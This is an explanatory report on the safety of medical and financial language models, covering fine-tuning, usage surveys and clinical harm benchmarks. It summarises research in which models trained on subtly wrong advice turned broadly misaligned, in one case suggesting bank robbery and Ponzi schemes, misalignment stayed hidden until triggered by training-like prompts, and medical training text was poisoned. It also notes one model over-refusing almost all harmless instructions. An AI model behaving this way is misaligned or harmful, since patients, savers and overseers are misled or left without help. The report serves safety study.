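# Safety Risks of Specialised Language Models in Medicine and Finance

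## What specialised medical and financial models are and how their advice reaches people

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next becomes more likely. Later rounds train the model to answer questions and decline certain harmful requests. Developers built GPT, Claude and Gemini this way. These are general models because their developers sell them for all purposes, even if someone uses one to ask about a rash or a pension.

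A specialised model is a language model, or a product built on one, that a developer has adapted to a single field. The developer may change the model itself, the documents it works from, or only the product around it, and many products combine these methods. The choice of method matters for safety because each leaves different weaknesses in place, and results from one kind of system may not apply to another.

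### Three ways of specialising a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples from the field. A current medical example is Google's MedGemma 1.5. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), its developers trained a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a general model, on medical text and images. The data added for this release included about 606,000 examples of chest X-rays and reports from an Indian hospital system and 336,000 microscope slides of tissue with written diagnoses.

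MedGemma 1.5 scored 69.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Its predecessor scored 64.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model, scored 95.1%. But on EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs, MedGemma 1.5 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro, with 76.8% against 63.4%. A small model with the right training data can beat a large general one on a narrow task and still do far worse on general medical questions.

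MedGemma's advice is supposed to reach people only through what developers build on it, not through patients consulting the model directly. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) presents such models as starting points for developers to evaluate and adapt. The Decoder reported in *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* that the licence requires approval as a medical device before anyone uses the model for direct diagnosis or treatment.

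In finance, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) trained five general chat models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on about two million samples, as described in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*. About 54% of the samples were financial, including market analysis, regulatory documents and accounting data. Most of the rest was translation and general text, which the developers included to guard against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns new ones. A model can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests in this way. Caillaut and colleagues concede that specialised financial models often become obsolete soon after a new generation of general models appears.

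Retrieval can give a model specialised knowledge without changing its parameters. Software searches a store of documents for passages that seem relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from them. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for American doctors, draws on medical journals. Its agreement with the JAMA Network covers the full text of JAMA and its sister journals, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. The operator can add a new guideline to the store overnight without retraining the model, and a doctor can open and check the source. The answer can still be wrong if the search picks the wrong passage or the model misstates what a passage says.

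Company filings are an obvious source for retrieval systems that answer financial questions. Caillaut and colleagues describe FinanceBench, which tests such systems on questions about US Securities and Exchange Commission filings and includes answers and supporting evidence. About 8% of the samples they used to train their models were for retrieval, so the models combine specialised training with retrieval.

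The remaining method is to design a product around a general model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and fitness apps, available at first to a small group of users. The company described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The model behind it was partly specialised, since OpenAI had drawn on feedback from more than 260 physicians and now also describes dedicated training for health conversations.

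OpenAI has since dropped the separate space. It found that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside that space, and the version it opened to US adults in July lets ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Readers of a safety test of "ChatGPT Health" therefore need to know which version the testers used.

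In finance, design also affects regulation, so the same underlying model could be regulated in one product but not in another. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, does not regulate general chatbots, but a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*.

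### Tools for professionals and tools for the public

Some of these products are open only to professionals. OpenEvidence asks for the number that the US government issues to licensed healthcare providers, and is free to them because drug and device companies pay for advertising, as Boing Boing reported in *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). OpenAI has a separate product for clinical teams, which it described in November in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, but any logged-in adult in the United States can use Health in ChatGPT.

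Professionals have more chances to catch a model's error than members of the public do. A doctor may recognise that a suggested dose is ten times too high. She has also examined the patient and can order a test, and a pharmacist will see the prescription. Somebody at home at night has little besides the model's answer to go on. Likewise, an investment adviser with a client's file open is better placed to spot bad advice than a saver using a phone.

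Review by a professional is a weaker check than it sounds, though. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) points out that people are more likely to accept a model's errors without noticing them when the model is usually right, a tendency called automation bias. The professional is also not always experienced. *Have a thorny medical question?* (Lohr, 2026) describes an overnight shift at Mount Sinai hospital in New York when a patient arrived with puzzling symptoms, and two medical students and a resident (a doctor still in training) turned to OpenEvidence within seconds.

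When members of the public ask a model about health, the person typing is often not the patient. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about somebody else's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). A daughter asking about her father can pass on only what she has noticed or he has told her.

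### From a question to an action

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes has been vomiting since the morning. She tells a chatbot that she feels sick and very thirsty, and that her husband thinks it is a stomach bug. She asks whether it can wait until Monday. She may have diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a shortage of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. It can be fatal and needs emergency treatment.

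If the model's training text included many cases of stomach bugs but few of ketoacidosis described in patients' own language, the model may favour a stomach bug as the explanation. The patient also does not think to mention that she is breathing fast and has skipped her insulin because she was not eating, and a model that answers without asking questions will not find out. Connecting the model to her medical records would only partly help. OpenAI warns that connected records may be incomplete or out of date, and may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking.

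The answer itself may be wrong. Early in 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health on written scenarios. Some of its answers directed patients with ketoacidosis to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of to the emergency department, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (Digital Health, 2026). Advice that is less urgent than the case requires is called under-triage. The researchers also found that most recommendations shifted towards less urgent care when family or friends played the symptoms down, as the husband does with his remark about a stomach bug.

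A sound answer can still fail if it puts the advice to go to hospital in the fifth paragraph, after rest and small sips of water, because she may stop reading before she gets there. She then decides what to do, and no clinician sees the exchange. If a doctor had put the same case to OpenEvidence, the doctor could have noticed her breathing and tested her blood, whatever the tool replied.

Financial advice reaches people in a similar way, but the harm may stay hidden for months. A 34-year-old man with £20,000 in a savings account asks a model whether to move it into a fund that tracks the world's share markets. The model's training text repeats the reasonable rule that shares tend to beat cash over long periods. That text ends at a certain date, so its interest rates and tax allowances may be outdated. The man does not mention that the money is the deposit for a flat he hopes to buy next year,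 or that he owes £6,000 on a credit card.

The model recommends the fund, which might be fair advice for many people his age. He takes "an average of 7% a year" to mean what he will earn by next summer and moves the money that evening. If share prices fall by a fifth before he needs the deposit, he loses £4,000 of it. A human adviser working under the usual rules would have had to ask about his plans and debts first. He may not feel he needs one, as 38% of the young investors in the FCA survey thought it fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output.

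Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark measures harmful medical recommendations, distinguish harms of omission from harms of commission. Omission means failing to recommend something the person needs, such as a critical test. A chatbot that suggests an antacid for crushing chest pain and never mentions an ambulance causes this kind of harm, even if every sentence in its answer is true. Commission means recommending something the person should not do, such as taking ibuprofen for back pain when they have a bleeding stomach ulcer. The same distinction applies to financial advice, where a chatbot might fail to mention a person's credit card debt (omission) or urge them to cash in a pension early and pay a needless tax charge (commission).

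Suitability is the requirement that financial advice fit the client's circumstances, aims and tolerance for loss. The share fund could suit the man's retirement savings but is unsuitable for next year's deposit. A model cannot judge suitability without facts that the user may not think to give.

Over-reliance is when people follow advice that is wrong, like a driver who follows the satnav past a warning sign and down a closed road. Under-reliance is when they ignore advice that is right. A warning that made people distrust every answer would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

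### How many people use them

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% had brought at least one use of AI into their practice, much of it for paperwork. The headline figure of 81% counts "any awareness or use" and includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The figures more relevant to advice are the 39% who used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and the 17% who used it to assist diagnosis, up from 12%. These figures cover any AI, general or specialised.

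OpenEvidence's own figure is higher than the AMA's 39%. The company told NBC News that about 65% of US doctors used its tool in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to a report excerpted in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. For December 2025, OpenEvidence had reported about 18 million consultations by logged-in, verified US clinicians, up from 3 million a month a year earlier. Some of the gap between the company's figure and the AMA's may be growth between winter and spring. Some may come from how users are counted, since the company includes a doctor who looks something up once in April, but she might not tell a survey that the tool is part of her practice. The company also has an interest in reporting a large number.

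According to Boing Boing, Anupam Jena, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital who is studying 90 million OpenEvidence queries, estimates that about 60% of searches concern clinical decisions. In these searches, a doctor describes a patient and asks what to do.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. These two uses leave the most room for under-triage, because no clinician has yet seen the person.

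Other polls land somewhat lower:

| Who counted | When | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Health (2026), with Gallup | October–December 2025 | more than 5,500 US adults | one in four had used AI for health information or advice |
| SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* | February–March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice |
| KFF (2026), a later poll | published June 2026 | US adults | 29% used AI chatbots for it at least monthly |

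The questions differ between rows, so the rows do not show a trend. However, the use of AI for health information has grown. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and older and among first-time users.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses records of conversations, whereas surveys rely on people's memory. It covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, more than any other of the 28 subjects, and 49% of the people had at least one conversation in which it was a main or secondary subject. The participants were volunteers who already used ChatGPT, which helps explain why the 49% is so much higher than the shares found in polls. Worldwide, OpenAI counted more than 230 million people a week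 with health questions in January 2026 and more than 300 million in July. Nearly all of this is use of general chatbots, and none of these figures separately counts the people who have connected their records to Health in ChatGPT.

There is less evidence on savers. On 24 July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and around two-thirds did so occasionally or regularly. The sample came from an online survey platform and excluded people over 40, so the results cannot be generalised to British savers as a whole, especially those deciding how to draw on a pension.

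## What domain training does to a model's safety

Fine-tuning a general model on harmless examples, such as medical exam questions or company accounts, can make it somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on examples of wrong advice can make it behave badly even on subjects far from medicine or finance.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

A model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Adjusting all of them is expensive, so many developers use low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation). It leaves each original matrix W as it was and learns a correction to add to it:

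new weights = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. B might have 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,000 columns. Training adjusts only the 128,000 numbers in A and B, under 1% of the size of W. Their product BA is also a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, so the correction can alter every entry of W. But because B has only 16 columns, the correction can change the output in at most 16 independent directions.

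Nothing in this procedure protects refusals. Training adjusts A and B to make the answers in the new examples more likely. If none of the examples contains a harmful request, training does not penalise a correction that happens to weaken refusals. The corrected matrices also process every prompt, including prompts unrelated to medicine. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) cites earlier work showing that refusal often depends on the first few tokens of a reply. Training on thousands of exam questions teaches a model to start every reply with an answer, and this pattern may carry over to a request for help with a poisoning.

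The problem became widely known in 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on harmless general-purpose instructions and both models gave more harmful responses on average afterwards. Those models are now outdated, but Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found the same effect in two newer small models. After harmless fine-tuning, both complied with substantially more of the 440 unsafe instructions used to test them.

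To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own answers to the training questions instead of on answers written by people. Compliance with unsafe instructions rose much less. This suggests that most of the damage comes from content or style that is new to the model, rather than from fine-tuning itself. Specialist data might therefore do more damage than everyday questions and answers, but they did not test it.

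Chance also affects how safe a model is after training. In the most extreme case reported, a model complied with either 73% or 82% of the unsafe instructions after four passes through the same data, depending only on the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. A developer who trains one model and tests it once could easily be misled.

### Medical models and the general models they came from

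Medical training could conceivably make a model safer, since medical writing is full of warnings. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. They put each model in charge of a simulated robot attendant in a patient's room and gave it 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore a sounding emergency alarm or give a patient medicine labelled for somebody else. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

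Medical training did not significantly reduce the violation rate overall. The medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 45% of the time if the training had no effect (p = 0.451). Only seven of the 14 models improved. With so few pairs, the comparison cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction.

The average also hides differences between model families. The UltraMedical models violated the principles less often than the Llama models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did so more often. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma did worse than its Gemma 3 counterpart, and the 27-billion-parameter version did better. A medical label therefore does not indicate whether a model will refuse a harmful order.

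The choice of general model seems to matter more. Across all 72 models in the study, the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Newer and larger open-weight models tended to do better. All 14 medical models were open-weight. A hospital that replaced a proprietary general model with one of them might lose more safety by changing the base model than it could gain from the medical training.

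Nakao and Takemoto also added a reminder to be responsible to the prompts of the 17 worst models, and the average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. But the smaller MedGemma's refusal rate for harmless instructions rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, which would make it useless as an attendant.

### Small models in healthcare, law and finance

Paramkusham's own experiment covered finance, which commands to a hospital robot reveal little about. He fine-tuned three small models (1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters) on healthcare, legal or financial data. He used two versions of the data, four training methods and three random seeds, for a total of 216 runs.

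He measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular but false answers. Higher scores are better. He also sent each model 200 plainly harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse. The table shows the averages for ordinary low-rank fine-tuning on unaltered healthcare and financial data.

| Model | Measure | Before | After healthcare data | After financial data |
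|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Truthfulness | 0.531 | 0.462 | 0.475 |
| | Requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Truthfulness | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.456 |
| | Requests not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | Truthfulness | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.355 |
| | Requests not refused | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% |

Paramkusham expected fine-tuning to make every model less trustworthy, but the results only weakly support this. Gemma-2 2B lost more than a tenth of its truthfulness score in both fields, while Llama 3.2 1B became slightly more truthful after financial training. Refusals weakened in both models, though mostly by a few percentage points, and legal data barely changed them. TinyLlama's refusals could not weaken because it had none before fine-tuning.

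In the second version of the data, many of the questions contained misleading statements and some labels were wrong. These changes made no consistent difference. Confusing questions are evidently a much milder problem than the systematically wrong answers discussed below.

Three of the training methods were meant to protect refusals, but none reduced the number of harmful requests that Gemma and Llama failed to refuse. One was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. It had no effect because the model learned almost nothing from the pairs. The training loss stayed at about 0.693 (ln 2), the value for a model that cannot distinguish the better answer from the worse.

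Another method, replay, mixed examples from a public collection of helpful and harmless conversations into the domain data. It raised the share of requests that models failed to refuse by 9.6 percentage points on average, and by 44.7 points for Gemma with healthcare data. Results also varied widely between runs. Three Gemma runs on financial data, identical except for the random seed, failed to refuse 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of requests. The replay runs used far more legal and financial data than the ordinary ones, which makes the two harder to compare, but this cannot explain the large rise in healthcare, where the amount of domain data was the same.

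The remaining method trained a separate safety correction on the same public conversations and added half of it to the domain correction:

new weights = W + B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂

Adding half of the safety correction, B₂A₂, to the domain correction, B₁A₁, left refusals almost unchanged, with unrefused requests rising by 1.3 points, but Gemma lost more of its truthfulness. An earlier version of Paramkusham's code added the small matrices before multiplying them, as (B₁ + ½B₂)(A₁ + ½A₂). This gives the safety correction a quarter of its weight instead of half, and adds two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that neither round of training had produced. With that version, unrefused requests rose by 9.1 points.

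These remedies probably failed because of the safety data. Most of the preferred answers in the public collection are helpful replies, and few are refusals. Training Gemma on these answers alone, with no medical or financial data, raised the share of requests it did not refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%. The failure is therefore mainly evidence against this choice of examples, and a set made up of refusals might work better.

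Paramkusham also found and corrected an error in his own scoring. His program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", typed with a straight apostrophe. Llama 3.2 1B often used a curly apostrophe, so the program counted those refusals as compliance. The first version of the paper had reported a collapse in safety after legal training, when the model appeared to comply with 70.2% of harmful requests, but the corrected figure was 10.2%.

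Even when scored correctly, refusal tests cover only a small part of what can go wrong with advice. Refusals do matter when, say, a suicidal person asks for a lethal dose. But the woman with ketoacidosis who asks whether she can wait until Monday is making a legitimate request, and the danger is that the model answers it wrongly. A model could refuse all 200 of Paramkusham's harmful requests and still tell her to rest. TruthfulQA comes closer to testing this, but its questions cover common misconceptions, not judgement about a particular patient or saver.

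The models' small size is another reason for caution, because Paramkusham's percentages may not hold for larger models. Nakao and Takemoto found that larger open-weight models violated the principles less often. Models this small appeal to a clinic or start-up that wants to run one on its own computers, but the products most doctors and patients use probably rely on much larger ones.

### Restoring refusals without retraining

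If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, a developer may be able to repair them by editing the weights directly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes such a method. It builds on earlier findings that a model's internal activity differs along a particular direction between harmful and harmless prompts, and that strengthening the activity along this direction makes the model refuse.

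The method starts with the original general model. Its developers average the model's internal activity over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract one average from the other. This gives candidates for the refusal direction, and they choose the one that best switches refusal on and off. Call it r. Next they run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and work out which part of a weight matrix W is most active on them. Call that part W̃. The edit is then:

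new weights = W + α r rᵀ W̃

The number α sets the strength of the edit. For any input, the term rᵀW̃ measures how strongly the harm-related part of the layer already points towards refusal, and the edit adds more in the same direction. For a harmless prompt, this value should be close to zero, so the edit should change little.

Chhabra and colleagues applied this to five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. A financial version of Gemma 2 improved the most, complying with about 72% of harmful requests about finance before the edit and 7% after. A medical version of Gemma 2 went from 20% to about 5%, and a medical version of Llama 2 from 29% to 12%. The financial version of Llama 2 barely changed, going from 8.45% to 7.05%, a difference of two requests out of 142. These figures compare each fine-tuned model before and after the edit, so they do not measure how much harm the fine-tuning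 had done.

The edit made the models only slightly less useful. On 1,000 harmless instructions, the rate of mistaken refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. The largest rise was in the financial Gemma, whose score on a general reading test also fell from 91% to 86%. Some models remained vulnerable to deliberate attacks. One automated attack still succeeded 47% of the time against the financial Llama, down from 62%, and Chhabra and colleagues expect attackers to find ways around the edit.

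The method also needs a suitable setting for each model and access to the weights, which a company that fine-tunes a proprietary model through a paid service does not have. It repairs only refusals. The edited models scored within a few points of their earlier results on medical and financial questions, so a model that gave poor advice before would still do so.

### What wrong advice does to a model

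Training on wrong answers is far more dangerous than training on harmless ones. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a general model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether bad advice has the same effect. They had the company's GPT-4o model write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health and personal finance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling a person never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail.

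They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked 44 questions, most of them unrelated to the training field. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, and the correct sets did not. When someone who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

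Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is a problem for developers, because a person checking the training data would notice the obviously wrong answers first.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Malicious characters typically give bad advice, so training can easily make bad answers more likely by strengthening such a character, which also brings out the rest of its behaviour. To test this, they looked for features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable themes. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the models trained to give bad answers made them behave better.

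Smaller models show the effect too. Haseeb and Tahir trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a general model with 3 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice and another on risky financial advice (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, October 2026). On 168 questions outside the training field, the medical copy gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time and the financial copy 34.5%. A copy trained on harmless medical advice gave no misaligned answers out of 112, but that test was smaller and used different questions.

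These figures are not enough to conclude that bad financial advice corrupts a model more than bad medical advice does, because Haseeb and Tahir trained one copy on each set, and the sets may differ in more than their subject. The rates also depend heavily on the questions. On another nine questions, the rates were 38.9% for the medical copy and 50.7% for the financial one.

The form of the examples seems to matter as well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the internal changes that different kinds of bad data produce. In one model, the changes from medical and financial advice pointed in much the same direction, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical. The changes from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity close to zero. Medical and financial examples share a format in which a person asks for advice and receives it, which is also how people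 use specialised models.

Risky financial advice can look ordinary. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a data set in which the bad answers recommend, for example, putting an emergency fund into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. Someone could find similar suggestions on an investment forum.

### Diluting, correcting and retraining

The experiments with wrong advice mostly used data that was entirely bad, whereas a real data set would contain at most some bad examples among many good ones. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. The feature linked to malicious characters was already more active when 5% were wrong, although the test questions detected no misalignment at that level.

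Mixing ordinary chat into the training data can weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trained two general models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, with ordinary chat making up half of each training set. Five of the six resulting models showed negligible misalignment on ten unrelated questions. The sixth, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 points). The test used few questions and covered only behaviour outside the training field, so a model that did well on it could still give patients the bad medical advice it learned.

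Diluting harmful training data with harmless data may also hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in a remark about being bored. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless chat. The model behaved well on almost all ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to answer in a format resembling code.

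Dubiński and colleagues did not test medical or financial advice. If their result extends to it, specialised products would be especially at risk, because a developer might test the model with general questions and find nothing wrong, while almost every question from its users would resemble the training data. A safety test for a medical model should therefore include a wide range of medical questions, phrased much like the training examples.

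The same caution applies to retraining. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on correct health advice. After 35 short steps, only 0.5% of its answers to the standard questions were still misaligned. But when Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code as many as 10,000 examples of good conversation, prompts that resembled code could still bring back the misalignment.

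Correcting bad training examples appears to reduce misalignment more than deleting them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. The researchers selected a quarter of the bad examples and either deleted them or replaced each with a correct answer to the same question. Replacing them cut the rate of misalignment by about a third and improved the model's answers to new medical questions. Deleting them had little measurable effect, perhaps because the remaining three-quarters were enough to teach the bad behaviour. Rewording the selected examples while keeping the bad advice brought no clear benefit, so the improvement seems to come from the correct content.

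A short round of training on corrections did more to repair an already misaligned model than the same amount of training on ordinary chat. Corrections for other medical questions worked about as well as corrections for the original ones, so a developer who suspects bad data but cannot find all of it could still use this method.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that researchers compared several changes to the training process and found none that fully prevented the broad misalignment while letting the model learn the narrow behaviour. This limitation matters less for developers of medical software, because they don't want the narrow behaviour either.

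### Contaminated text and ordinary training data

Bad medical information can also enter a model earlier, in the text from which it first learns language. Alber and colleagues simulated this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by planting false medical statements in a popular training data set. A small amount was enough to produce harmful models, according to a summary by the US government agency AHRQ, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone, the team's hospital, puts the amount at as little as 0.001% of the training data.

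This differs from emergent misalignment. The study tested for false or harmful medical content, which a model could produce while behaving well on other subjects. The effect was also modest. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions.

The contaminated models did as well as clean ones on common benchmarks, which is more worrying because a hospital choosing between them by exam score would have no reason to prefer the clean model. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught about 92% of the harmful content, but according to the review's figures, nearly a fifth of what it flagged was harmless.

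In all of these experiments, researchers chose or wrote bad data on purpose, whereas developers of real products try to keep it out. A tutorial on building medical training sets, *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, advises removing any example with harmful content. Caillaut and colleagues, who built the financial models described earlier, had a large general model grade their question-and-answer examples for accuracy, relevance and other qualities, and kept those that scored at least four out of five. They intended the general text in their data to preserve the original models' safety training as well.

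The rates of 26.8% and 34.5% come from models trained on sets of bad advice, so they do not estimate how often a commercial medical or financial model is misaligned. A carefully built data set might contain a few per cent of honest mistakes. It is unclear whether these would have the same effect as consistently bad advice, since they would not all err in the same direction.

The filtering of the training data is a weak spot. Caillaut and colleagues warn that a language model used to judge financial models' answers may lack the expertise to assess them accurately. The same limitation would apply to the model that filtered their training data. It would presumably catch advice never to see a doctor more easily than a plausible-sounding recommendation to invest an emergency fund, and subtle errors did slightly more damage in the OpenAI experiments. A doctor or financial adviser could check a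 random sample of the examples to estimate how many errors the filter had missed.

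## How often clinical recommendations are harmful, and in what way

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) to measure how often a model's medical advice could harm a patient. Its questions are based on ones that primary-care doctors sent to specialists. The benchmark compares each answer the model gives with a list of actions that physicians have rated for benefit and harm.

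The two main sets of results, from December 2025 and July 2026, cover different models and use different scoring, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### Real questions and rated actions

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a doctor writes to a specialist, who replies after reading the patient's record. Wu and colleagues started with 16,399 consultations and narrowed them to 4,356 recent ones with a reply. Three physicians sampled these at random and picked 149 with clinically significant questions and enough detail to answer them. Specialists then reviewed these, and the final benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

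These cases are messier than exam questions, which usually contain the facts needed for the answer and little else. A busy doctor may include irrelevant history and forget something important. To test how much such details mislead models, Wu and colleagues also made ten variants of each case, with changes that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

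The cases are not a random sample of medical practice, so the results may not apply to hospital wards or to simple visits for a sore throat. Doctors tend to write to specialists about problems that puzzle them, the selection favoured significant questions, and most of the patients were not urgently ill.

To build the list of actions, the researchers asked eight general models for good and bad recommendations in each case. They merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then rated each action independently, for a total of 12,747 ratings. This method could miss actions that none of the eight models suggested, in which case the benchmark would not detect an omission that all models share.

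The rating scale runs from 1 to 9. It joins an established method for judging whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its risks to the World Health Organization's definitions of how severe a harm is:

| Rating | Verdict on the action | Error | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The model should recommend it | Leaving it out (omission) | 9 severe, 8 moderate, 7 mild |
| 6, 5 or 4 | Uncertain | None | None |
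| 3, 2 or 1 | The model should not recommend it | Recommending it (commission) | 3 mild, 2 moderate, 1 severe |

An error counts as severe only if all the raters called it severe; otherwise it counts as moderate, so the count of severe errors is conservative. The raters mostly agreed. For 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, their scores fell within three consecutive values, such as 7, 8 and 9.

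### From an answer to a score

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple urinary tract infection. The right actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. The wrong ones include an unnecessary scan, opioids for the pain and a trip to the emergency department.

Suppose the panel rated the urine test 7, the antibiotic 8, the advice on when to come back 8 and the scan 3. (These ratings are invented for the example.) A model recommends the urine test, the antibiotic and the scan, but does not tell the patient to return if she develops a fever or back pain. Recommending the scan is a mild error of commission, and leaving out the advice to return is a moderate error of omission.

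The July version gives mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. The appropriate actions that the model recommended are worth 1 + 8 = 9 points. Precision is the share of its recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended, both by weight:

precision = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90

recall = 9 / (9 + 8) = 0.53

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

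Omitting the advice lowers the model's score far more than recommending the needless scan. If all three raters had given that advice a 9, leaving it out would have been a severe error, and the case would have scored zero. Partly covered actions earn half credit, and recommending an action of uncertain value lowers precision slightly.

The July version also lowers recall for answers longer than 1,573 characters (about 250 words). Without this correction, a model could improve its score by listing everything a doctor might do.

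The December version reported three separate scores. Safety counted harmful errors of both kinds, with weights of 1, 5 and 25, so the scan in the example would have counted 1 against the model and the missing advice would have counted 5. Completeness measured how much of the appropriate care the model recommended, and restraint measured how well it avoided actions of doubtful value. A high restraint score alone is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a model that recommends nothing would get a perfect score for restraint and zero for completeness.

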